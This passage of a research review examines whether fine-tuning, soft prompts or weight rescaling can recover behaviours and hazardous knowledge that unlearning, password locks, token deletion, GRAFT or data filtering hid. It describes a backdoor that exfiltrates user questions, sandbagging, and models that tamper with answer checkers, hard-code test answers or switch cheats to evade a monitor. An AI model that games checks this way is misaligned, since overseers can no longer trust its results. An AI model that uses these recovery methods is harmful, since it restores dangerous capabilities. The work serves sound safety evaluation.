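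*Password-locked models*, an earlier forum post from Redwood Research, had found a clear failure of this kind. Four small Pythia models learned to add as many as ten numbers step by step, but without the password they left out the seventh number and all later ones. Reinforcement learning barely improved their accuracy without the password. It did teach a locked model to write positive product reviews, but it worked equally well on a model that had seen only negative reviews, so that result is not evidence of unlocking. The post notes that longer or more skilled training might have solved the addition task.

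These locks may be easier to open than others. The team gave the capable models extra training on the task before locking them, which made the hidden skill unusually prominent. Among 18-million-parameter models trained on a toy task, those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked by later fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team tried to detect models that another had made to underperform, also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

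A deleted inoculation token resembles the easier case, because Africa and Holmes attached the behaviour to it by fine-tuning a finished model.

### How small the change can be

An attacker may also need to change very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gap between pretrained and fine-tuned performance.

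*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shrinks a LoRA update to as little as one trainable number. Using reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, brought a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on school mathematics problems. An update that small can't hold the skills needed to solve them, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy, possibly because it also trains the model to imitate wording that doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

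Neither study used locked or unlearned models, but their results suggest that the size of the update is unlikely to be an obstacle. A single replacement embedding with 5,120 entries has almost 400 times as many adjustable parameters as the update Morris and colleagues trained.

A hidden ability can look the same as a missing one before any training, because the model fails in both cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes telling them apart by measuring how much information the model absorbs during training. This is the total number of bits needed to encode the correct answers, using the model as it was just before it trained on each example, minus the bits the final model would need for the same answers.

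Here is an invented example with four answers, where the final model needs one bit for each.

| Case | Bits needed during training | Total | Final model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored ability | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 bits |
| New ability | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 9 | 4 | 5 bits |

Both models perform equally badly before training and equally well after it, but the one with the stored ability needs only one example and absorbs less information from the data. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to language models and finds that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance if the ability is already there.

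### Why the attacker can ignore the old trigger

A model can regain a stored ability with less training than it took to learn, because an attacker only has to reverse the change that hid it. Learning to program requires a model to build up many computations across its layers, but later training can hide that skill just by changing when the model uses it.

Xu and colleagues give a similar account of reversible unlearning. If unlearning changes the weights of each layer i by a small amount Eᵢ, the change in the output is roughly the sum of the separate effects of each Eᵢ. A small change near the output can drastically alter the model's answers while leaving earlier computations intact, in which case a small correction reverses it. When the changes are large and spread over many layers, their combined effects begin to outweigh the separate ones, and brief training can no longer undo them.

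A toy model shows what this means for a deleted token. Suppose the probability that a model gives reckless advice is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + s·t))

Here t is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent, s is the model's sensitivity to the token, and b is its general tendency to be reckless. Inoculation has set b to −4 and s to 8, so p is 98.2% with the token and 1.8% without it. Deleting the token's embedding fixes t at 0, so nobody can use s to raise p.

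The attacker now trains on examples of reckless advice under ordinary prompts. Because t is 0 in all of them, training never changes s and never has to discover what the token was. It only raises b. Gradient descent on −log p, with a step size of 1, adds 1 − p to b at each step:

| Step | b | Reckless advice without the token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 1.8% |
| 1 | −3.02 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −2.06 | 11.3% |
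| 3 | −1.18 | 23.6% |
| 4 | −0.41 | 39.8% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 54.7% |

After five steps, the behaviour no longer depends on a trigger. The formula doesn't include the weights that determine what reckless advice looks like, because the attacker didn't need to change them.

A real model has no single number b, but the experiments with password-locked models are consistent with this picture. Training on a few examples without the password restored the skill, including on problems outside the training set. Fine-tuning an NIP model on reckless answers would therefore probably recover the behaviour quickly, whether or not a soft prompt could. No one seems to have published such a test.

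Such an attack also works through a fine-tuning service that accepts only text, where an attacker couldn't supply a replacement embedding. The provider can then defend the model only by controlling the training data and testing the result. The experiments with public articles show that screening the data can fail to prevent the recovery of unlearned knowledge. It isn't known whether harmless-looking data would also be enough to restore reckless advice.

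The attack matters more when the behaviour is hard to teach. Many models can quickly learn to give reckless advice, so an attacker with suitable examples could train an ordinary open model instead. Detailed knowledge of pathogens, which Lee and colleagues lock behind a control token, is much harder to teach from a few examples, so recovering it would save an attacker far more work.

### Can ordinary training revive a dormant behaviour?

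People often train a model further with no interest in its hidden behaviours, and this could be enough to restore unlearned knowledge. Yi-6B regained most of its accuracy after training on unrelated, general text that any customer might use, although the model was badly damaged before that training.

The closest evidence on dormant triggers is *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026). They planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 that makes the model send the user's question to an outside server and use the reply in its answer. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with clean data and an unmodified reward, raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on the training questions and between 13% and 30% on other questions.

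The increase came suddenly. Qwen never contacted the server during the first 144 training steps, then did so nearly every time by step 300. The training method compares several answers to the same question and scores each by

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers, and only the one that used the server is correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so that answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others have about −0.4. Training then makes the model more likely to contact the server, so it produces more such answers to reward.

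This revival still needed an attacker to plant the behaviour and keep the server running with correct answers throughout training. The model's initial tendency towards the behaviour also had to be strong enough. When only 2% of the earlier fine-tuning data contained the backdoor, the same 600 steps of reinforcement learning failed to amplify that tendency.

Lai and colleagues also made a version that contacts the server only when a trigger phrase is present. On new questions with the trigger, the rate rose from about 1% to 30% on Qwen and from near zero to 73% on Claude Haiku. Without the trigger, it stayed at zero on Qwen and around 7% on Claude Haiku. The trigger had to appear often in the reinforcement learning data for this to work, so the team chose a common instruction for multiple-choice questions.

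A deleted token can't appear in anyone's training data, so ordinary reinforcement learning could not strengthen the model's response to it. The larger risk is the part of the behaviour that remains without the token. After NIP, models still hard-coded test answers about 5% of the time, well above the rate from which the planted backdoor grew. Hard-coded answers pass the tests, so reinforcement learning on coding tasks might reward them and make hard-coding common again. Such training can also teach hard-coding to a model that never did it, so a developer would need to train an ordinary model the same way to tell whether the inoculated behaviour had come back or been learned anew.

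## How can a test tell recovery from new learning?

If a model gives reckless advice after an attack, it may have stored the behaviour all along or learned it from the attacker's data. If it still gives safe advice, it may have lost the behaviour, or the edit may have damaged the model so badly that it can't do much. A single score after the attack can't tell these cases apart, so a test has to attack other models as well.

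### How an attack can teach

The speed of an attack is a poor guide to whether a model has recovered a behaviour or learned it anew. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited different parts of a model to suppress a memorised secret, then trained each version on the secret itself. The edited versions gave the secret with over 90% probability after one to three steps, while the unedited model took two steps. When the training data contain the answer, a quick return is weak evidence of what the weights held beforehand.

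Leaving the answers out of the training data doesn't always rule out new learning. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose markedly, although it could not have stored those answers. The questions apparently share patterns that help a model guess. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained on all of TOFU except the questions to be forgotten still answered a considerable share of those questions correctly, including some that seem hard to infer.

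Prompts can add information too. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier attack that put an optimised prefix of 100 tokens before each question and reached nearly 55% accuracy on WMDP-Bio. With four options, one answer takes two bits, so correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token of the prefix can carry at most about 15 bits, and the whole prefix about 1,500, which is enough to hold the answers. But the search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no obvious source for the answers to the others.

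Feng and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive. They trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the WMDP-Bio test, then optimised a prefix on that copy using seven questions. Adding the prefix to the test raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge, though it may instead have made the model better at multiple-choice questions. Either way, the original model had not undergone unlearning, so a similar gain of about 14 points on an unlearned model would not prove recovery.

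The answer format also affects the score. One such attack scored 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. Someone who wants usable instructions needs the written answer, so a test should score written answers.

Inspecting a successful soft prompt doesn't reliably tell recovery from new learning either. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish soft prompts optimised on a model that had seen TOFU from those optimised on a model that hadn't. It separated the soft prompts it was trained on, but its results for unlearned models were unclear.

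### Attacking a model that never had the behaviour

The most direct control is a model that never learned the behaviour and receives the same attack. Any gain in that model must come from what the attack taught it or from general abilities that the attack drew out. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses as its ideal a model retrained without the forgotten content, in which harmless fine-tuning should not bring that content back.

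*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared image classifiers that had unlearned a class with models retrained without it. The retrained models provide a baseline that makes relearning speed informative. The researchers showed each model five examples of the forgotten class and counted the training epochs until it recognised at least 90% of that class. Models treated with two of the unlearning methods, SSD and POUR-D, needed fewer epochs than the retrained models, and the ranges did not overlap.

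The control should differ from the edited model as little as possible. O'Brien and colleagues built a control for their quarantine token with the same system prompts and the same fine-tuning on risky advice, but without the special midtraining. Its tokenizer split the token's name into ordinary pieces. This control was as misaligned as a model fine-tuned with no system prompt, so the wording of the prompts could not explain the benefit of the midtraining.

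The attacks on both models also need to use the same data and the same number of steps, vectors and restarts. Using the same learning rate may be unfair, because it can be too low for one model and destructive for another. It is better to let the attacker try the same range of settings on each model and choose among them using questions that are not in the final test.

### Testing facts the attacker never saw

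A never-trained control for knowledge learned in pretraining would require training a whole model again on filtered data, which few researchers can afford. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by splitting the facts to be forgotten into two sets, T and V. The developer makes the model unlearn both sets, then the attacker fine-tunes it on T and tests it on V. If the facts in V can't be worked out from those in T, correct answers on V must come from information left in the weights after unlearning.

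Their definition of removal is strict. For example, if a model is trained to unlearn whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the information is gone only if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been the other year. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero. Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, so they use accuracy on V as an estimate.

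They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on material the model should retain, a form of representation misdirection called RMU, and training on wrong answers. Each attack used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. Some questions were about the years of historical events, some covered general exam subjects, and others came from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. When unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%, the attack brought accuracy on V to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

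A fourth dataset contained random birth years for invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model. Because the years are random, knowing one person's birth year doesn't help the model guess another's. A model that had never seen any of them scored 31.2% after the attack, compared with 25% for guessing. That was the best result from several attack settings, so some of the difference is probably luck.

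For two of the three methods, the attack recovered much less of this fine-tuned information than of the pretrained information. Invented facts give a cleaner control, but they may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it would be on real hazardous knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their attack recovers knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the unlearned birth years to 35%, and the attack raised it to 83%.

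The design works better for separate facts than for general behaviours, and Deeb and Roger say it doesn't cover abilities such as programming. Reckless advice has the same problem, because a model that learns to be reckless about sports can become reckless about finance too, so testing on another topic doesn't rule out new learning. Testing the deletion of an inoculation token therefore requires the never-trained control, which is practical because the behaviour came from fine-tuning.

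### Calculating the share recovered

Three scores are enough for a first estimate. A is the attacked model's score, N is the never-trained model's score after the same attack, and R is the score of the model with its token restored. Then

share recovered = (A − N) / (R − N)

In an invented example, an attacked model scores 0.60 for reckless advice, a never-trained model scores 0.45 under the same attack, and the model with its token restored scores 0.80.

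share recovered = (0.60 − 0.45) / (0.80 − 0.45) = 0.15 / 0.35 = 43%

The naive ratio, 0.60/0.80, is 75%. If the never-trained model had also scored 0.60, the naive ratio would still be 75%, but the share recovered would be zero.

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is a naive ratio, although both of its scores are measured after the attack. On four-option questions, a model that only guesses still scores about 25%, so the rate can't be expected to fall to zero. If the original model scored 80% after the attack, guessing would give a recovery rate of 31%. Their results below 35% on the birth years may therefore reflect almost no recovery. Subtracting chance changes the high rates less. With the same assumed 80%, a rate of 88% becomes 83%.

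Small differences between runs can change the share a lot. If A varied from 0.55 to 0.65 between random seeds in the invented example, and N from 0.40 to 0.50, the share could be anywhere from 17% to 63%. Repeating only the attack would miss part of this variation, because retraining the inoculated model can also change the result. Africa and Holmes, for example, trained three versions of each model but ran their gradient search on only one.

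The scores before the attack matter too. Suppose the inoculated model started at 0.20, because some of the behaviour leaked without the token, and the never-trained model started at 0.05. If the attack raised both scores by 0.40, the whole gap between them would have existed before the attack. The 43% would still measure stored behaviour, but the attack would have uncovered none of it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with unequal starting points by comparing versions of the models that have nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material and similar losses on general text.

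The formula also becomes unreliable if R and N are too close. Africa and Holmes count a password lock as valid only if the password raises the danger score by at least 0.10. On OLMo's finance task, the password raised the score by only 0.07, which leaves little to recover. A large attack budget causes the same problem because the control learns almost everything, so it is better to report the share at several budgets, starting with very small ones. An attack that also teaches the model can push A above R, giving a share over 100%.

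### When resistance is collapse

A model can resist an attack because the model itself no longer works. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods and used a relearning attack with a fixed budget to try to restore hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity in 11 of the resulting Llama-3.1-8B models. The table groups the models by what unlearning had done to them. A large increase in perplexity on general text means the model now predicts ordinary text badly.

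| Unlearning methods | Hazardous accuracy lost, relative to the original | Perplexity on general text, compared with the original | Accuracy regained in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.5% to 0.6% | 1 to 1.7 times | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 9% to 54% | 1 to 1.1 times | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| GA, GD, LoKU+FILA | 55% to 59% | About 100 to 1,000 times | 0 to 1.2 points |

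Accuracy regained is not enough to judge whether a model resists the attack. The first and last groups look equally resistant by that measure, but the first had lost no knowledge and the models in the last had collapsed. RMU and Adaptive-RMU, which left general text almost untouched, regained 27 and 30 points. Some of that gain could be new learning, because the test had no control model that had never learned the material. But the attack hardly improved the three models that still had their knowledge, which suggests it taught few new answers.

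TRIAGE adds a measurement of the weights that can flag such cases before anyone runs an attack. For each weight, it takes the gradient of the loss on a set of texts, squares it and averages over the texts. This gives a list F of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. The change caused by unlearning is

ΔF = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

If a model had only two weights, with sensitivities of 3 and 4 before unlearning and 3 and 3.5 afterwards, the change would be 0.5/5 = 10%. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate this change separately for the hazardous texts, for related texts that the model should keep, and for general text. RMU changed the sensitivities by 7.1% on hazardous texts and 0.2% on general ones. Gradient ascent (GA) changed them by 4.2% and 15.3%, so it affected general texts more than the hazardous texts it was meant to target. Ataee and Triantafillou present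 the measure as a way to choose which models need further tests, and it doesn't show whether knowledge is gone.

Damage to a model can also look like recovery. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, classifiers treated with the unlearning method SCRUB recognised the forgotten class again within four or five epochs, but their accuracy on all the other classes was 0%. A classifier that puts every image in the forgotten class would produce the same result. A test therefore has to measure general ability after the attack as well as before it.

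### What a failed attack shows

If an attack fails after 500 steps, the result shows only that this attack needs more than 500 steps with those data and settings. The behaviour may still be in the weights, and another attack may recover it in far fewer steps.

The attack's settings alone can decide the test's result. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), relearning attacks recovered nothing when the learning rate was very low and destroyed the model when it was very high. Attacks using SGD, a simple optimiser, recovered nothing from any model, including the control that had never been trained on the forgotten data, while those using another optimiser, Adafactor, ruined every model. An evaluator who tried only SGD could have declared every unlearning method robust. Deeb and Roger attacked a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. After searching widely over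 learning rates and training lengths, they reached about the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the unprotected model.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* shows that one failed recovery attempt can be misleading. It reports fine-tuning an edited model for 50 steps on background text that never mentioned the secret. The probability of the secret stayed below 0.3%, and it also stayed below 2% in a randomly initialised model. By this test, the edited model looked like one that had never known the secret. Yet a classifier reading the edited model's internal state could still detect the memorisation perfectly, and one step of training on the secret itself brought it back.

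A failed attack is stronger evidence that a behaviour is gone if the same attack can recover a behaviour known to be hidden. Africa and Holmes's gradient search passed this check in four of six cases on the English-label models.

### A minimal test for each edit

No one seems to have published a complete test of this kind for either edit, but both need only a few models.

| Role | Deleted token | Ablated direction |
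|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | Inoculated model without the token's row | Model with the direction ablated |
| Upper reference | The same model with the row restored and the token in the prompt | The same model before the ablation |
| Never-trained control | Base model fine-tuned in the same way, with safe answers in place of the reckless ones | A model never trained on the behaviour, with the same direction ablated |
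| Attacks | A soft prompt, and fine-tuning on reckless answers under ordinary prompts | Adding a multiple of the direction to the state, and the same fine-tuning |

For the deleted token, the attacker could train on reckless sports advice and the evaluator could score finance advice. Reasonable sizes would be one, four and sixteen vectors for the soft prompt, and one, ten and a hundred examples for the fine-tuning. To check that the soft-prompt search works, the evaluator could start it from a slightly altered copy of the deleted row, where it should succeed easily. The evaluator would need to run each attack with several seeds and test every model's general ability before and after.

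Advice also has to be scored by a judge, and the choice of judge can affect the control. Africa and Holmes had a second model rate whether 240 answers were believable, and it agreed with their main judge on 85% of them. But the second judge rated 75% of the base model's answers believable, while the main judge rated 62% believable. With the second judge, N would probably be higher and the share recovered lower.

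If the token controls access to knowledge, as in the method of Lee and colleagues, the evaluator can also use the held-out-facts design. The attacker trains the model on half of the hazardous questions, and the evaluator tests it on the other half. The upper reference is the model's accuracy with the token present.

Adding back a multiple of the ablated direction adjusts only one number, which can hardly encode information from the attacker's examples. The addition can still create a behaviour that the model never learned from harmful data, as Nadaf's persona directions did, so the evaluator must also apply it to the never-trained control. The evaluator should also ablate a random direction in another copy of the trained model to see how much of any lost behaviour is due to general damage.

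A tester should run the fine-tuning attack twice, once with a run-time hook that keeps removing the direction and once without it. If the behaviour returns with the hook on, and by more than in the control, the model can produce it along other directions. If it returns only with the hook off, the training probably rebuilt the part the developer had removed.

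## Which removals have taken longer to undo?

Fine-tuning has generally taken longer to restore knowledge that developers kept out of a model, or gathered into specific parameters and then deleted, than knowledge they suppressed after training. How much longer varies widely between experiments. To restore the knowledge, attackers had to fine-tune one filtered model on about 100,000 tokens of text and another on up to 305 million.

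Deleting a token hides a behaviour but leaves the weights that produce it in the model. A developer can instead make training store the behaviour in parameters chosen in advance and delete those parameters afterwards, or prevent the model from learning the behaviour at all.

### Gathering knowledge where it can be deleted

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, chose the parameters in advance. Their method, selective gradient masking, sets aside a few attention heads and MLP units in every layer before pretraining starts. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups, and training treats each group differently:

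| Text | Parameters the model uses to read it | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as the unwanted subject | All | Only the set-aside ones |
| Marked as clearly something else | All except the set-aside ones | All except the set-aside ones |
| Unmarked | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the set-aside parameters to zero. The middle row prepares the model for this by making it practise without them.

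Suppose a model has one ordinary weight r and one set-aside weight f, both starting at 0, and its knowledge of biology is r + f. Each biology text adds 0.2 to each weight it can change. After five texts, ordinary training gives r = 1 and f = 1, so deleting f removes half the knowledge. If masking stops the texts from changing r, then r = 0 and f = 1, so deleting f removes all of it.

The unmarked group matters because no classifier finds everything. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, and left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unmarked. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. Once the set-aside parameters handle Spanish, unmarked Spanish text seems to change mainly those parameters too.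 If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

The larger test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The team set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer, about 4.2 million parameters in total. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science (the strict filter). They also applied RMU, the unlearning method from earlier sections, to an ordinary model. They then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as the ordinary model did.

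| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens | Compute penalty, general topics | Compute penalty, related sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | – | – |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | −15% | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 5% | 38% |

The compute penalty is the share of training compute the ordinary model could have done without while still predicting such text as well as the filtered model. The penalty is negative for the filters on general topics because the freed compute was used to train on more general text.

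Wikipedia's biology articles contain roughly 137 million tokens. The attacker needed about two thirds of that amount to undo masking or filtering, and about a tenth to undo RMU. The filtered models are an approximate control for a model never trained on the removed material, and the masked model took as long to recover as they did. This is good evidence that the deletion removed most of what would have helped an attacker.

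Masking may not have removed all of the model's biology knowledge. Shilov and colleagues also compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its weaker general ability. During retraining, the masked model's error on biology text at first fell faster than that of the weakly filtered model, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only superficially removed. The models were too small for tests of hazardous knowledge, so the results measure how well they predict text, not whether they can answer questions correctly.

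Masking could in principle give a developer two models, one with the set-aside parameters for trusted users and one without them for everyone else. But in the main experiment, the full model was so poor at biology that an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute. Letting biology text change some shared weights reduced this figure to 30% but made the removal somewhat less thorough.

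### GRAFT's two branches

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to fine-tuning in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, which introduces the GRAFT method mentioned in the first section. GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of parameters, a retain branch and a forget branch, to the MLP in every layer. A monitor flags examples of the unwanted behaviour. Flagged examples change only the forget branch, with a doubled gradient, and all other examples change both branches. In most versions, some of the training uses the retain branch alone, so that it learns to work without the forget branch. The developer deletes the forget branch before release.

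Ward and colleagues designed GRAFT for reinforcement learning with a monitor that misses some cheating. Punishing only the cheating the monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in other ways. In one of their small test environments, a model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers. The monitor caught "actually" but not "indeed", so a model that lost reward when caught learned to write "indeed" every time.

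In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and could tamper with the code that checked its answers. The monitor detected one of three kinds of tampering. When training penalised detected tampering, the model switched to another kind and used it in about 26% of its attempts. With GRAFT, the model tampered in up to 38% of attempts while it had both branches, but in only 1.6% after the team deleted the forget branch. Its success rate on the puzzles was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the team trained both branches on everything and then deleted one, the model still tampered in about 22% of attempts, so the drop to 1.6% depended on the routing.

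The largest test of GRAFT was a single training run of Qwen3-32B on transcripts of coding tasks. About half the transcripts contained cheating, and the team flagged a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks. A model trained only on the honest transcripts cheated on about 30%. GRAFT therefore reduced cheating more than leaving the cheating transcripts out of training did, though the experiment doesn't show how.

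GRAFT has two main weaknesses. If the model cheats on every attempt, it has no honest solutions to learn from. And because unflagged examples change both branches, some of the skill the model learns from them can end up in the forget branch, which the developer deletes.

### GRAFT against NIP

Africa and Holmes compared GRAFT with NIP on the same training data and flagged every harmful example. The next table shows recovery and retention for each method. Recovery is the highest share of dangerous and believable answers under prompts found by gradient search, and retention is the share of answers that kept the wanted historical background.

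| Model and task | Recovery: GRAFT | Recovery: NIP | Retention: GRAFT | Retention: NIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sports | 2.5% | 4.0% | 89% | 98.5% |
| Gemma, sports | 1.5% | 70.5% | 13% | 89% |
| OLMo, sports | 2.0% | 41.5% | 76% | 49% |
| Qwen, finance | 1.0% | 5.5% | 85% | 98.5% |
| Gemma, finance | 0.0% | 52.5% | 8% | 75% |
| OLMo, finance | 0.5% | 24.5% | 94% | 27% |

GRAFT is clearly the stronger defence against an attacker who types prompts, even optimised ones. On Gemma, however, it also removed most of the wanted trait, because the harmful examples also contained that trait and training put it into the branch that was later deleted. A lower learning rate did not solve this. On OLMo, GRAFT did better than NIP on both measures.

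Africa and Holmes reattached the forget branch to check that it held the behaviour. On sports and finance, the average unprompted danger score was between 0.68 and 0.87 with the branch and at most 0.11 without it. The check failed on the sycophancy task, where Qwen agreed with wrong answers slightly more often after the deletion. In two other cases, GRAFT broke down in training or produced a model that wrote nonsense. NIP did not break down in any experiment.

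No one seems to have published an attempt to fine-tune a GRAFT model until the unwanted behaviour returns. Africa and Holmes attacked it only with prompts. If the deletion works as intended, an attacker would have to teach the behaviour again. That should take as long as teaching it to a model fine-tuned only on safe answers, and longer than recovering it in an NIP model. The delay might still be short, because ordinary models quickly learn to give reckless advice.

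### Adapters that carry the behaviour during training

GRAFT separates wanted and unwanted behaviour while the model learns both. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, teach the unwanted behaviour first:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. These can come from a different source than the main training data.
2. Freeze this adapter, leave it attached, and train a new adapter on the main data, which show both wanted and unwanted traits.
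3. Discard the frozen adapter and release the model with only the new one.

The frozen adapter serves the same purpose as the prompt in inoculation prompting. A frozen adapter with random weights had almost no effect, so the adapter must encode the trait to have much effect.

An adapter can also carry an ability that no prompt would bring out. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model didn't know. An inoculation prompt didn't stop the model from learning the cipher, but with an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

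Riché and colleagues tested the method in nine settings, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The simplest version strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. In three of the settings, they looked for prompts that brought the unwanted trait back without asking for it, such as negations of the inoculation prompt, and found none for the simplest version. More elaborate versions, which learn when to weaken the adapter, kept more of the wanted trait but were easier to trigger.

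Africa and Holmes got worse results on sports advice. Their models kept the historical background in only 1% to 6% of answers. On Gemma, typing the English label still produced misaligned answers 44% of the time, no better than the 39% without any inoculation. Discarding the adapter therefore doesn't guarantee that the released model is free of the trait. These tests used only prompts, so they don't show how quickly fine-tuning would bring the trait back.

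### Leaving the text out of pretraining

The most thorough way to prevent a model from learning something is to remove the relevant text before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, did this for hazardous biology with models of 6.9 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing the filter took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, or 305 million tokens.

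The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, its classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The filter removed over 8% of the training data. Filtering also doesn't prevent someone who already has a hazardous document from pasting it into the prompt and asking the model to work with it.

The protein study applied the same idea to protein-sequence models by leaving viral proteins out of their training data. Filtering lowered performance on tasks about viruses more in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, but took more compute for larger models.

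An attack from October 2026 casts doubt on the language-model result. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, point out that two models can behave identically and still learn at different speeds. Attention multiplies two quantities, a query and a key. If an attacker multiplies all the query weights by 8 and divides all the key weights by 8, every product stays the same, and so does every answer.

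Training, however, depends on how a product is split between its weights. Suppose a query weight a and a key weight b have the product 1. A gradient step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so a small step changes the product in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 64 when a = 8 and b = 1/8, so the product changes about 32 times as fast in the second case.

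Rosati and colleagues trained the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* on questions from WMDP-Bio. They did three runs of 293 steps for each model and averaged the results.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
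| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling takes one pass over the weights and no data, and it removed most of the filtered model's apparent resistance. The last row also shows that tests of a defence can mislead. After rescaling, the unfiltered model, which had kept all its knowledge, looked harder to attack than the filtered one.

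Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering, which is slightly stronger than their data support. On the held-out questions, the better measure of recovered knowledge, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, though with three runs each, that gap could be chance. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps of the original study, and it used plain SGD. The mathematics is exact only for plain gradient descent, so other optimisers may respond differently to rescaling.

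Their theoretical point is firmer. They construct a model that always gives the same output, so the output carries no information about the right answers. The earlier layers still compute features that distinguish the answers, and in one case a single training step restores the ability. Proving that a released model's output carries no information about the answers therefore doesn't show that relearning will be slow.

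### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Developers can also use the removed text to push a model away from a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a collection of educational web pages, removing a fifth of the tokens. Every 50 steps of pretraining on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. The attacker then fine-tuned the model on articles from PubMed, a medical archive, until it predicted such articles as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

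| Method | 113M model | 224M model | 521M model | 1,030M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

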